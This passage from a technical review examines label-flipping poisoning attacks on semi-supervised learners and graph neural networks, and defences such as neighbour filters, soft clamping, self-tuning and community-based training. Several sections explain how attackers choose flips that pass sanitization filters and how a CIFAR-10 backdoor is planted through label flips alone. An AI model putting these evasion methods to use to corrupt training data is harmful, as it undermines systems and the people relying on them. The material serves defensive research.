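In the bottom row, flipping $b_1$ does no harm without a filter. With the majority filter, $b_1$ gets its negative label back, but $b_2$ and $b_3$ now each have two positive neighbours out of three, so the filter makes them positive. It also makes $a$ negative. Three correct labels become wrong, and so do both predictions. A second pass of the filter restores the labels that the attacker supplied, a third brings the errors back, and further passes keep alternating between the two. An attacker who knows about the filter would flip $b_1$ rather than $a$ and cause twice as many errors.

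This graph is a difficult case for the filter because it has only one positive label, but the same problem can occur in larger datasets. Suppose there are two classes and one has $m$ labelled examples. At most $m-1$ of each example's $k$ neighbours can share its label, even if the whole class lies close together, so a majority filter removes all $m$ labels when $m - 1 < k/2$. With ten neighbours, this happens to any class with five or fewer labelled examples. With more than two classes, a rare class may survive because the opposing votes are split.

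The same arithmetic applies to small clusters within a common class. Suppose five positive examples form a cluster, and the seven nearest labelled neighbours of each are the other four and three negative examples. With clean labels, each keeps its positive label by four votes to three. If the attacker flips one of the five, the filter corrects it, because its four neighbours in the cluster are still positive. But each of those four now has only three positive neighbours and four negative ones, so the filter wrongly relabels all four as negative.

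Scarce labels also make class borders more of a problem. If labelled examples are spread evenly over a flat surface, reducing their number from 5,000 to 50 makes the radius of a circle containing the ten nearest labels ten times as large. Many more correct labels then have a class border inside their circle. Near a border between a densely labelled class and a sparsely labelled one, the dense class supplies most of the votes, so more of the mistakes fall on the sparse class, whereas Paudice and colleagues expect them to fall equally on both.

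A smaller $k$ reduces all these mistakes, but it also makes the filter easier to evade. If the attacker flips $g$ labels that are among one another's nearest neighbours, each has $g-1$ neighbours with the same wrong label, and the whole group passes a majority filter when $g - 1 > k/2$. That takes seven flips when $k$ is 10, but only three when $k$ is 3. A 5% budget on Cora ML allows seven flips, which is enough for two groups of three.

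The filter also tends to make mistakes on important labels. In label propagation, a label has a large share in many rows of $K$ when few other labelled nodes are nearby. Comparison with neighbours is least informative for these labels, because the nearest other labels are far away and may belong to another class. Wrongly changing one or two of them could therefore reduce accuracy by more than the slight loss seen in the supervised tests.

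Deleting suspicious labels instead of changing them makes no difference in the six-node graph. Without a label on $a$, the only labelled node that $u$ can reach without passing through another is $b_1$, so the score of $u$ is still $-1$. Adding the unlabelled nodes to the vote does not solve the problem either, because their labels must be inferred from the given labels. If the attacker flips $a$, label propagation makes $u$ negative too, and the vote of $u$ then supports the wrong label on $a$.

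The defender could combine the filter with the rechecking that Franci and colleagues tested, by having a person check the labels that the filter flags. This would save the correct label on $a$ with one check. It would not catch the flipped label on $a$, because the filter does not flag it.

### Attacks designed to pass filters

The standard reference for experiments with attackers who know the defence is Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Their attacker adds new training examples and chooses both the features and the labels, which is more than a label-flipping attacker can do. They tested five filters, each of which scores every example and removes the 5% of each class that look most unusual.

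| Filter | What makes an example look unusual | Does flipping its label change its score? |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | It is far from the centre of its class | Yes |
| Slab | It is far from the centre of its class along the line that joins the two class centres | Yes |
| Loss | A model trained on all the data fits it badly | Yes |
| SVD | It lies outside the few directions that explain most of the variation in the features | No |
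| Nearest neighbour | It is far from its fifth nearest neighbour | No |

The nearest-neighbour filter here measures how isolated an example is. Unlike the filter that Paudice and colleagues propose, it does not check whether the example's label agrees with those nearby, so a flipped label on an ordinary example gets the same score as a correct one.

The classifier is a linear support vector machine, and the attacker may add up to 3% of the number of examples in the clean training set. For the Enron spam data, which has 4,137 training examples, the limit is about 124 added examples. The attacker also knows the clean training data, the test data and how the defender trains the model.

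Koh and colleagues evade the filters in two ways. One is to place the poisoned examples close together. A poisoned example far from all clean data doesn't look isolated if several others surround it. Grouping also helps against the loss filter, because a model that fits one example in the group fits the rest as well, so training is more likely to fit them. Koh and colleagues prove that grouping need not make the attack less effective against two-class support vector machines and logistic regression. As long as the filter allows a fixed, convex region for each class, copies of two examples, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied attack of the same size could produce.

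The other way is to search only among examples that the filter will accept. This suits the L2 and slab filters because adding 3% to the data hardly moves the class centres, so the attacker can work out in advance which region the filter allows. The loss filter is harder to predict because its scores depend on the model that the defender ends up training. The attacker therefore starts by choosing a bad model, one with a high test error that still fits the clean training data fairly well. They then look for poisoned examples that this model fits well and that push training towards it. If the attack works, the defender's model resembles the chosen one, so the poisoned examples have low loss and mostly pass the filter.

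The table gives the test error with 3% poison. Koh and colleagues ran each of the five filters separately, and the right-hand column gives the lowest error among them.

| Data | Error on clean data | Error after the attack, with the best filter |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogs and fish | 1.3% | about 8% |
| MNIST ones and sevens | 0.7% | Hardly changed |

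The filters stopped all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried. An earlier version of their strongest attack, which did not keep the loss of the poisoned examples low, raised the error on the spam data to only 10.0% against the loss filter, so a defender who tested the filter on that version alone would have greatly overestimated its protection.

The MNIST result shows that filters can work on some data. Earlier work had proved that the L2 and slab filters together limit the damage on MNIST when the attacker adds only a few per cent more data. Koh and colleagues suspect that the spam and film data are easier to attack because they have many more features and less clearly separated classes, but they leave the question open.

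Hiding the details of training from the attacker helped only the loss filter. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training after one pass through the data, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but the attacks still worked against the other four filters.

### What carries over to an attacker who can only flip labels

An attacker who can only flip labels cannot make copies of an example or move it to a more harmful position, so the proof that two examples suffice does not apply. Koh and colleagues also tried a more limited attacker, who took test examples, flipped their labels and added them to the training data. This attack did much less damage than their main ones. They conclude that when the defender uses filters, an attacker seems to need control of the features to cause many errors with little poison.

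That conclusion may not hold when labels are scarce. Their classifiers learned from 1,800 to 25,000 labelled examples, and no single example had much effect. Their attacker had to create examples with unusual features to gain influence. In label propagation, the graph already gives some labels, such as the one on $a$, a lot of influence, which the attacker can exploit without changing any features.

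Both ways of evading a filter also have a version that uses only flips. Instead of placing poisoned examples close together, the attacker can flip labels that are already close together, as with the groups of three above. The attacker can also restrict the search to flips that the filter accepts. For a filter like the one that Paudice and colleagues propose, this is easy, because the lists of neighbours depend only on the features. If $F$ stands for the filter, the final scores are

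$$f_U = K\,F(y_L),$$

and an attacker who knows the features and the settings can compute this for any set of flips. Liu and colleagues' greedy search would work on it with one extra step per candidate. Their probabilistic solver would need a smooth approximation of the filter, since a vote changes in jumps.

Such a search would also find flips that make the filter damage correct labels, as flipping $b_1$ does in the six-node graph. Koh and colleagues excluded these attacks by assuming that the defender discards no clean examples, and they note that this assumption favours the defender.

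### Tests of filters against attackers who know them

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no semi-supervised test of a neighbour or loss filter against an attacker who knew the filter. Carlini's filter for unlabelled data addresses a different attack. The closest match is a supervised test in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026), where the attacker can change only labels and knows how the filter scores them.

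The attack is a backdoor, meant to make the model behave normally on ordinary images but classify images of one class as another whenever they carry a trigger, in this case a faint wave pattern. The attacker flips 1,500 (3%) of the labels on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and leaves the images unchanged. With no filter, the trained network classified 94.7% of dog images with the trigger as cats. A network trained on clean labels did this for 6.1% of them, because it sometimes confuses dogs with cats.

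Dey and Islam compare several filters that delete suspicious examples before the defender retrains the network. Their neighbour filter scores each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. Their prototype filter checks whether the image is closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own.

Both filters need features that place similar images close together, and the source of these features made a large difference. With features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, the neighbour filter barely beat chance, giving the flipped label the higher score in 54.6% of random pairs of one flipped and one correct label. With features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, that rose to 96.7%. The first network had learned to fit the wrong labels, which moved the mislabelled images towards their new class. For semi-supervised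 learning, this suggests checking labels against the original features, or a similarity graph built from them, rather than the hidden layers of a graph neural network already trained on the suspicious labels.

Loss filters have the same problem, since they measure how well a model fits the labels it was trained on. To catch 90% of the flips in the dog and cat test, Dey and Islam's loss filter had to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images, well over half of the training set, while the prototype filter had to delete 2,082.

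The attacker who knows the filter can score any flip in advance and uses only those that score below a chosen limit. The table shows the percentage of triggered dog images that the retrained network classified as cats. The filters deleted 2,728 images in the first row and 2,500 (5% of the data) in each of the other two.

| Attacker | Neighbour filter | Prototype filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the filter | 53.6 | 25.7 |
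| Chooses flips that pass the neighbour filter | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| Chooses flips that pass the prototype filter | 22.2 | 24.2 |

Dey and Islam conclude that the filter that performs best against an ordinary attack is the first to fail against an informed one. This holds for detection, but not for the networks trained on the filtered data. In one test, the prototype filter found only 1.4% of the flips that the attacker had chosen to get past it, while the neighbour filter found 58.5% of them. After training, however, the worst results in the table for the prototype filter (25.7%) and the neighbour filter (53.6%) both came from the attacker who ignores the filter. Avoiding detection had already made the informed attacks weak, and deleting suspicious images lowered their success by only another four or five percentage points.

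Here too, an adaptive attack was weaker than a transfer attack. The informed attacker chose which labels to flip, but did not choose new labels with the filter in mind or recompute the rest of the attack. Dey and Islam therefore do not claim that either filter is robust, and a better attack could do more damage than any in the table.

An attacker can flip more labels that the filter will miss when the classes overlap more. Dey and Islam counted the images of one class that could be given the label of another and still agree with at least half of their neighbours. They found 265 dogs that could be labelled as cats, but no trucks that could be labelled as deer. When they required the truck-to-deer flips to pass the neighbour filter at that threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.2%. The counts use correct labels for the neighbours, so they understate what an attacker can do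 by flipping several labels close together. Such flips help one another pass the filter, in the way that Koh and colleagues describe. The counts also cover only one dataset, whose classes DINOv2 already separates well.

The neighbour filter in this form does not work when labels are very scarce. Suppose CIFAR-10 had only 50 labels, five for each class. Each labelled image would have at most four neighbours of its own class among the nearest 20, so at least 80% of its neighbours would disagree with it. A rule that deletes every example with more than 50% disagreement would delete all 50 labels, whether or not there had been an attack. To keep any, the defender would have to use at most eight neighbours, and with eight, a correct label would survive only if all four others of its class were among them.

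Filtering requires a decision to keep or remove each label before the learner has used the unlabelled data. Label propagation can instead keep a suspicious label but let the node's score differ from it, with a penalty for the difference. The final score then depends on how strongly the rest of the graph supports a different label.

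## Label propagation that can overrule a given label

Ordinary label propagation fixes the score of every labelled node at its given label. Soft clamping replaces that rule with a cost, so the scores minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2 \;+\; m\sum_{i \in L} |f_i - y_i|^p .$$

The first term is the same smoothness energy as before. The second penalises the gap between each labelled node's score $f_i$ and its given label $y_i$. The weight $m$ scales the penalty, and the power $p$ sets how fast it grows with the gap. As $m$ becomes very large, the scores approach those of ordinary label propagation. When $m$ is close to zero, the smoothness term dominates and all the scores in a connected graph move towards a single value. At intermediate values of $m$, a labelled node's score can have the opposite sign to its given label, which means the method has overruled that label.

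### Label spreading

With $p = 2$, setting the derivative at a labelled node to zero gives

$$f_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} f_j + m\,y_i}{\sum_j w_{ij} + m} .$$

Each given label acts as an extra neighbour of its node, with a fixed score and an edge of weight $m$. Unlabelled nodes still take the average of their neighbours. All these equations are linear, so the scores are still a fixed matrix times the given labels, though the matrix is no longer $K$. In the random-walk picture, a particle that reaches a labelled node stops there with probability $m$ divided by the sum of $m$ and the total weight of the node's edges to other nodes. Otherwise it keeps walking and can stop at another label.

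The standard method of this kind is label spreading, which Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, proposed as a simple way to get smooth predictions from few labels. It repeats the step

$$F \leftarrow \alpha S F + (1-\alpha)\,Y .$$

The table $Y$ has a row for each node and a column for each class, with a 1 for each given label and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $S$ contains the edge weights, each divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' total edge weights, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The scores settle at $F = (1-\alpha)(I - \alpha S)^{-1} Y$, and each node gets the class with the highest score in its row. Zhou and colleagues show that $F$ minimises a smoothness term plus $\mu$ times a squared penalty, where $\alpha = 1/(1+\mu)$.

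Unlike the general objective, their cost function adjusts each score for the node's total edge weight before comparing neighbours, and its penalty also covers the unlabelled nodes, whose rows in $Y$ contain only zeros. This pulls the unlabelled nodes' scores towards zero, which makes it harder for those nodes to outvote a wrong label nearby.

Zhou and colleagues did not design label spreading to handle wrong labels, and they added none in their tests on digits and newsgroup posts. They fixed $\alpha$ at 0.99, which makes $\mu$ about 0.01, because they knew of no reliable way to choose settings with very few labels. Poisoning makes the choice harder because the held-out labels used to judge each setting may also be wrong.

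### One wrong label among correct ones

Suppose the attacker flips the label of $b_1$ in the six-node graph. Node $v$ then has three labelled neighbours, one positive and two negative, if we ignore the weak edge between $u$ and $b_1$.

Under the squared penalty, each labelled neighbour has the score $(f_v + m\,y_i)/(1+m)$, and $f_v$ is the average of the three. Solving for $f_v$ gives the average of the given labels, $-1/3$, whatever the value of $m$. Lowering $m$ loosens the wrong label, but it loosens the two correct ones equally. The score at $b_1$ itself is

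$$f_{b_1} = \frac{m - 1/3}{1 + m},$$

so the method overrules the flipped label only if $m$ is below 1/3.

With the absolute penalty, $p = 1$, the correct labels stay at exactly $-1$ while the wrong one gives way. The slope of the penalty at $b_1$ is $m$, which has to balance the slope of $2(f_{b_1} - f_v)$ from the edge, so $f_{b_1} = f_v + m/2$. Combining this with $f_v = (f_{b_1} - 2)/3$ gives

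$$f_v = -1 + \frac{m}{4}, \qquad f_{b_1} = -1 + \frac{3m}{4} .$$

The method now overrules the label given to $b_1$ if $m$ is below 4/3. The formulas hold up to $m = 8/3$, where $b_1$ reaches its given label and the result is the same as with a hard clamp.

| $m$ | Squared: score of $v$ | Squared: score of $b_1$ | Absolute: score of $v$ | Absolute: score of $b_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.33 | −0.11 | −0.95 | −0.85 |
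| 1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.56 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.73 | −0.33 | 1.00 |

The two penalties give different results because they limit a label's pull on its node differently. A squared penalty pulls with strength $2m|f_i - y_i|$, which is greatest when the label disagrees most with its surroundings, as a wrong label usually does. An absolute penalty pulls with strength at most $m$, regardless of the size of the disagreement. The two correct labels need only a small part of this maximum to keep their nodes at $-1$, so together they can resist the wrong label's pull.

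In this example $v$ gets the right class under either penalty, as it did with a hard clamp. Overruling $b_1$ changes a prediction only if some unlabelled node depends on $b_1$. Suppose $b_1$ had another unlabelled neighbour with no other edges. That node would always have the same score as $b_1$, so a hard clamp would misclassify it, but successfully overruling $b_1$ would correct the error.

Overruling also puts correct labels at risk. With clean labels and the weak edge restored, the absolute penalty gives $u$ a score of $-1 + 5m$, up to its usual 0.82. If $m$ is below 0.2, the three negative labels outweigh the correct label on $a$, and $u$ becomes negative. The weak edge also lowers the limit for overruling a flipped $b_1$ from 1.33 to about 1.15. Values of $m$ between 0.2 and 1.15 therefore keep $u$ positive when the labels are clean and overrule $b_1$ when it is flipped. For the squared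 penalty the range is only about 0.07 to 0.15, so a defender who has to guess $m$ is more likely to pick a useful value with the absolute penalty.

*Robust Image Analysis by L1-Norm Semi-supervised Learning* (2011) changes the smoothness term instead, because the usual squared version spreads the effect of wrong labels widely. In the simplest form, each edge adds a penalty of $w_{ij}|f_i - f_j|$, so an unlabelled node takes the weighted median of its neighbours' scores rather than the mean. The median of $1$, $-1$ and $-1$ is $-1$, so flipping $b_1$ would not change $v$'s score.

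None of this helps once the attacker controls a majority of the local labels. If they flip both $b_1$ and $b_2$, the signs reverse, and the score of $v$ becomes $1/3$ under the squared penalty and $1 - m/4$ under the absolute one. At $m = 1$, the absolute penalty gives $v$ a confident wrong score of 0.75 and overrules $b_3$, the only correct label left.

### A flip that cannot be repaired

If the attacker flips $a$ instead, all four labels are negative. A constant score of $-1$ has no differences between neighbours and matches every given label, so its objective value is zero for any $m$ and $p$. It is therefore the best solution under every penalty, and $u$ gets the wrong label.

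A better penalty would not solve this, because the data do not contain the information needed to correct the label. In a second world, where $a$ and $u$ really are negative and nobody has changed anything, the graph and the four labels would be the same as in the poisoned case. A method that uses only the graph and the labels must give $u$ the same prediction in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random does not help, because the probabilities of error in the two worlds add up to one. The same is true of filters and graph neural networks if they have no other information.

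The same reasoning applies to any region of the graph whose nodes all belong to one class, if the only evidence of that class is the $r$ labels inside the region. An attacker who can flip at least half of those labels can produce the same mixture of labels whether the region is positive or negative. A defender facing $q$ flips therefore needs at least $2q + 1$ labels in the region to be sure of recovering its class. The region around $v$ has three labels, which is enough for one flip but not two, and the region around $a$ has one label, which is not enough for any flips.

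Scarce labels make such regions common. If labels fall at random with an average of four per region, about 7% of regions get exactly one label and 15% get exactly two, so in more than a fifth of regions a single flip is enough to make the class uncertain. An attacker with a larger budget could also concentrate the flips in one region. On Cora ML, a 5% budget allows seven flips, and a region that received all seven would need 15 of the 140 labels to be safe.

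Liu and colleagues illustrate their attack with a similar case, in which one labelled node lies close to three unlabelled nodes and far from every other labelled node. Flipping its label changes all three predictions. When there are no other labels nearby, a defender needs information from elsewhere, such as a trusted person's recheck of $a$ or reliable knowledge that the graph contains both classes.

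### Tests with random wrong labels

Published tests of methods that can overrule labels mostly use random flips, which tend to leave a correct majority around each wrong label. Afonso and Berton (2020) compared several of these methods in *Identifying noisy labels with a transductive semi-supervised leave-one-out filter*, using ISOLET, a set of 7,797 recordings of people saying the letters of the alphabet. They used 1,040 labels, about 40 for each letter, and randomly changed a share of them to other letters.

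Gong and colleagues published SIIS ("semi-supervised learning under inadequate and incorrect supervision") in 2017. It allows only scores that are combinations of the smoothest patterns on the graph, which makes it hard for a single odd label to create a peak of its own. Its label penalty, the multi-class version of $p = 1$, adds up the unsquared distances between each labelled node's class scores and its given label. The smoothness term is also unsquared, and a third term favours the smoothest of the allowed patterns.

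Afonso and Berton propose a filter based on label spreading. It predicts each label from all the others by setting the label's influence on its own node to zero, then converts the scores into class probabilities. It removes the label that differs most from its prediction, subtracts that label's effect from the remaining scores, and repeats. Unlike Paudice and colleagues' filter, it lets distant labels affect one another's predictions through the unlabelled data.

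The table gives the percentage of examples assigned to their true class. Labelled examples are counted after the method has made any corrections to their labels.

| Examples | Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | Label spreading | 85.0 | 82.9 | 79.3 | 70.7 |
| Unlabelled | SIIS | 85.2 | 83.7 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| Unlabelled | Leave-one-out filter | 85.0 | 83.1 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
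| Labelled | Label spreading | 99.9 | 80.8 | 60.2 | 40.0 |
| Labelled | SIIS | 90.2 | 88.5 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
| Labelled | Leave-one-out filter | 99.9 | 94.0 | 87.6 | 78.5 |

Label spreading could have overruled labels but hardly ever did. With 40% of the labels flipped, it got 60.2% of the labelled examples right, almost exactly the share whose labels were still correct. A rough calculation explains this, assuming that $\alpha$ is 0.9, the value Afonso and Berton used for their filter, and that every node has the same total edge weight. A label then has a weight of at least 0.1 at its own node. Since only 13% of the examples have labels, all the other labels together have a weight of about 0.12 at that node, so they can overrule its label only if nearly all of them agree on a different class. With $\alpha$ at 0.99, the label's first contribution has a weight of only 0.01, against about 0.13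 for the others, so the label would be much easier to overrule.

SIIS corrected most of the flipped labels, but it also overruled nearly one in ten labels when all of them were correct. For the unlabelled examples, which are usually what the defender cares about, its advantage over label spreading was less than one percentage point with 20% of labels flipped and 2.3 points with 60% flipped. Overruling labels made little difference to these examples because most of them could be classified using other labels.

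Unsquared penalties don't guarantee better accuracy either. Afonso and Berton quote results from Gong and colleagues for two other methods that use them. With 40% of the labels flipped, large-scale sparse coding classified 78.5% of the unlabelled examples correctly and graph trend filtering 59.8%. Label spreading reached 79.3% in Afonso and Berton's own run, but with different labelled examples, so small differences in accuracy are weak evidence that one method is better.

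All these figures are optimistic, because they are best-case results and Afonso and Berton gave their filter the exact number of wrong labels. On real data the defender has to estimate this number. Afonso and Berton found that underestimating it still generally improved on plain label spreading, but overestimating it could be more dangerous, so they recommend a cautious estimate.

Random flips also spread the wrong labels over many classes. With 60% of the labels flipped, each letter keeps about 16 correct labels and its 24 wrong ones are divided among 25 other letters, so the correct class is still easily the most common. An attacker who changed one letter's labels to the same wrong letter would need only 21 flips, or 2% of all the labels, to give the wrong class a majority. The damage would be limited, since one letter accounts for about 4% of the recordings.

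### Self-tuning

Label spreading treats the scores as unknown and the labels as given. *Label Diagnosis Through Self Tuning for Web Image Search* (Wang, Jiang and Chang, 2009) treats both as unknown, so its method can remove contradictory labels and add new ones. *Robust and Scalable Graph-Based Semisupervised Learning* (Liu, Wang and Chang, 2012) describes the procedure in detail.

The cost is that of label spreading, but the labels in $Y$ may now change. For any fixed labels, the best scores are $F = PY$, where $P$ is the label-spreading matrix. Choosing the best labels as well is an integer problem that is too hard to solve exactly, so the method makes greedy changes. It calculates how fast the cost changes with each entry of $Y$. Liu, Wang and Chang write this rate as a product of several matrices, but without the class weights described below it simplifies to

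$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial Y} = \mu\,(Y - F),$$

where $Q$ is the cost.

Each round removes the label with the largest rate, which is the one whose class has the lowest score at its node. It also adds a label where the rate is lowest, at the unlabelled node with the highest score for any class. After a set number of rounds, the method propagates the revised labels through the graph. The full version gives every class the same total weight, so that a class with many labels does not dominate.

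With $b_1$ flipped and $\alpha = 0.9$, the own-class scores in the six-node graph are 0.29 for $b_1$, 0.36 for $b_2$ and $b_3$, and 0.46 for $a$, so self-tuning removes the flipped label first. With clean labels, $a$ has the lowest score, 0.40, compared with 0.48 or 0.49 for the other three. Self-tuning then removes the only positive label even though it is correct, and the class weights do not prevent this. The leave-one-out filter also starts with $a$, because every other label is negative.

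Afonso and Berton encountered a related problem on larger data. When they adapted self-tuning to only remove labels, it repeatedly removed them from the same class, so they had to change the selection rule. They tested the modified version on three small two-class datasets with 150 labels, 30 of which they had flipped at random. They measured the share of flipped labels that each method found while, on average, at least 80% of its removals were correct.

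| Data | Modified self-tuning | Leave-one-out filter |
|---|---|---|
| Digit1 (artificial images of a tilted 1) | 64.0% | 88.5% |
| USPS digits | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| COIL (photographs of objects) | 48.6% | 48.5% |

These results are for $\alpha = 0.9$. At 0.99, modified self-tuning did very poorly on Digit1, so the method seems to depend on a setting that is hard for the defender to choose. On COIL, whose classes form many separate clusters, both methods missed about half of the flipped labels. That fits the argument about regions, because 150 labels leave few for each cluster.

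Wang and colleagues developed self-tuning for image search, where the wrong labels came from people tagging Flickr photographs carelessly or ambiguously. Liu, Wang and Chang report a test with nine searches, such as "tiger" and "Golden Gate Bridge". For each one, the graph contained the first 1,500 images from the text search, and the method initially treated the first 60 as correct. The average share of relevant images among the top 100 rose from about 0.67 to about 0.87, much higher than with propagation that did not revise the labels. This test is more realistic than one with independent label flips, because careless tagging can produce clusters of similar mistakes. However, nobody placed the mistakes where they would do the most damage.

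### Flips chosen by an attacker

A defender can also use propagation to correct labels, by replacing the given labels with the propagated ones and training a different model on the result. This requires a soft clamp, a leave-one-out prediction, or some labels the defender trusts.

Taheri and colleagues studied label correction for malware detection, where an attacker may pass off malicious programs as harmless ones. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) describes their two defences as responses to an attack that uses silhouette clustering to choose which labels to flip. A silhouette score measures how well an example fits its own cluster compared with the nearest other one. The flips were therefore deliberate rather than random, but the attack preceded the defences, so a good result would not show how they cope with an attacker who has studied them.

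Franci and colleagues ran the most direct test of label spreading against deliberately chosen label flips. They chose the flips with the same influence ranking they used against label propagation. As the number of flips grew on CIFAR-10, the error of models trained on the inferred labels rose about half as steeply as it did with label propagation. The rise was also less steep on MNIST and RCV1.

This is a transfer attack. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a label's influence score and the error from flipping it was about 0.95 for label propagation but only about 0.6 for label spreading. Some of label spreading's apparent robustness may therefore be due to the attacker picking the wrong labels.

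Label spreading also probably overruled few labels in this test. Franci and colleagues set the clamping factor to 0.1. In scikit-learn, their software library, this factor is $\alpha$, so each labelled node took 90% of its score from its given label at every step. If all nodes have the same total edge weight, label spreading cannot overrule a label when $\alpha$ is below 0.5. The damage was more likely smaller because a low $\alpha$ shortens the reach of every label, since each step along the graph multiplies a label's effect by 0.1.

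Adapting the attack to label spreading would be easy. The scores are still linear in the labels, so the attacker can replace $K$ with the label-spreading matrix and run Liu and colleagues' solvers as before. Keeping $\alpha$ secret might not help much, since guessing the kernel parameter $\gamma$ wrong weakened the attack so little in their tests.

The absolute penalty breaks this linearity, so an attacker would have to solve the propagation problem again for each set of flips. This is slower but not difficult, because the problem is convex and a greedy search solves it only once per candidate. Self-tuning and the leave-one-out filter also take little compute to simulate. None of the tests described here included an attacker who simulated the defence.

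Such an attacker would avoid flips like the one on $b_1$, which correct labels nearby can outvote. One option is to flip most of the labels in a region, as with $b_1$ and $b_2$, so that the defence overrules the correct labels that remain. If the defender uses propagation as a label corrector with an absolute penalty and $m$ below 4/3, those two flips produce three wrong labels for the next model. An easier option is to flip labels like the one on $a$, which have no other labels nearby. Such labels also tend to be influential, so an attack computed against ordinary label propagation may already choose many of them.

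## A community-based defence for graph neural networks and its re-evaluation

A graph neural network (GNN) can predict a different label from the one given for a training node, but in practice it usually predicts the given label, even when that label is wrong. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial label-flipping attack and defense for graph neural networks*, identify this overfitting as a key reason why flipped labels do so much harm. They present an attack called LafAK and a defence that uses communities in the graph, and describe their work as the first study of adversarial label flips against GNNs.

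### How LafAK chooses its flips

To avoid retraining a GCN for every candidate set of flips, Zhang and colleagues attack a simplified network whose trained weights have a formula.

They begin with a two-layer GCN and remove its non-linear steps. What remains averages each node's features over its neighbours twice and then applies a single list of weights $\theta$. If $\hat{A}$ is the normalised edge matrix and $X$ the table of features, the averaged features are $\hat{X} = \hat{A}^2 X$. Fitting $\theta$ with the usual classification loss still has no formula, so they use the squared difference between the predictions and the labels $-1$ and $+1$ instead. Lingam and colleagues write the solution as

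$$\theta^* = (\hat{X}_L^\top \hat{X}_L + \lambda I)^{-1} \hat{X}_L^\top\, y_L ,$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. The scores at the unlabelled nodes are then

$$f_U = \hat{X}_U\,\theta^* = M\,y_L .$$

The matrix $M$ depends only on the graph and the features. It has the same role as $K$ in label propagation, although its entries can be negative and its rows need not sum to one. The two-level problem reduces to finding the label flips that make the most signs of $M y_L$ wrong.

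LafAK does this search much as Liu and colleagues' probabilistic solver does, by taking gradient steps on each label's probability of being flipped.

In a Chinese summary of the work, *图神经网络的对抗标签翻转攻击与防御* (张, 2021), the first author, Mengmei Zhang, gives an example from Polblogs, a network of 1,490 political blogs in which each blog's label is the party it supports. With 40 labelled blogs, four flips chosen by LafAK reduced test accuracy by about 29%, compared with an average of 2.5% for four random flips. The attack also transferred to two other GNN designs, GAT and GIN, and worked almost as well when the attacker replaced the true labels of the unlabelled nodes with a GCN's predictions.

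LafAK handles only two classes. On a graph with more, it flips labels between the two most common classes and leaves the others alone.

### Training on communities as well as labels

Zhang and colleagues found the overfitting by comparing accuracy on training and validation nodes. Poisoning hardly changed how well a GCN fitted its training labels, but it widened the gap between training and validation accuracy. The network had memorised the flipped labels and generalised worse as a result.

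Their defence, which later papers call CP (for "community-preserving"), makes this harder by giving the network a second task that does not involve the given labels. The defender places the nodes in a low-dimensional space with an existing method such as DeepWalk, which puts two nodes close together if random walks tend to visit both. K-means clustering then sorts the nodes into groups, and each node's group becomes its community label. The network learns to predict both kinds of label by minimising a loss of the form

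$$\sum_{i \in L} \ell(p_i, y_i) \;+\; \beta \sum_{i \in S} \ell(q_i, c_i) .$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which compares the predicted class probabilities $p_i$ with the given label $y_i$. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, compares the predicted community probabilities $q_i$ with the community label $c_i$ over a chosen set of nodes $S$. The two tasks share the network's lower layers but have separate upper layers. If fitting a flipped label changes the shared layers in a way that makes the communities harder to tell apart, the second term rises.

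Bissessur and colleagues later describe CP inconsistently, as a regularisation method in one place and as a one-off attempt to restore labels before training by combining information from neighbours in another. The original work supports only the first description. Zhang and colleagues present the community task "as regularization" in their abstract, and the community loss is part of training throughout. Only the clustering happens before training, and it creates community labels without changing the given ones. CP therefore never repairs a flipped label, which stays in the first term until training ends. It can only make that label harder to fit.

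In the six-node graph, a sensible clustering would put $a$ and $u$ in one community and $b_1$, $b_2$, $b_3$ and $v$ in the other. If the attacker flips $b_1$, the community task encourages the network to represent $b_1$ like $b_2$ and $b_3$. This similarity makes it harder to give $b_1$ a different class, so the two correct labels tend to outweigh the flipped one. If the attacker flips $a$, the network can still separate the two communities, but all four labels are now negative and no label indicates that the first community should be positive. Like soft clamping, CP can help only when most of the labels in a community are correct.

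The community-based defence has one advantage over a filter that compares labels with one another. Its communities come from the graph and the features, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot change them.

Zhang and colleagues tested CP against LafAK on four datasets and reported substantial improvements over an ordinary GCN. The gain was smaller on PubMed, and Zhang suggests in the summary that this may be because its community structure is weaker. Adding the community task also made GAT, GIN and RGCN more robust. On its own, RGCN, which is built to resist changes to edges and features, did not stop LafAK, and neither did a nearest-neighbour filter that deleted or relabelled suspicious training nodes. Zhang's explanation in the summary is that such a filter needs many labels to compare, which is consistent with the problems that scarce labels cause for Paudice and colleagues' filter.

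LafAK's formula leaves out the community task, so these tests used a transfer attack. Their value as evidence about CP also depends on how strong LafAK is and on whether the comparison with the undefended GCN was fair.

### How earlier tests mismeasured the attacks

*Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* (2022) introduced another attack. It builds on a result about decoupled GCNs, which average over neighbours and transform the features with a neural network in separate steps. Training such a model is equivalent to propagating the labels through the graph and then training a network on the propagated labels, with weights that change during training. Liu, Huang and Yi therefore attack only the propagation. Their maximum gradient (MG) attack calculates how fast the error of the propagated labels grows as each given label changes, then changes the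 labels with the largest rates to the highest-numbered class. The attacker can compute the propagation from the features without knowing the graph, and can use the attack on any number of classes. Liu, Huang and Yi report that it is as effective as LafAK. One weakness is that it treats class numbers as quantities, although the numbering is arbitrary.

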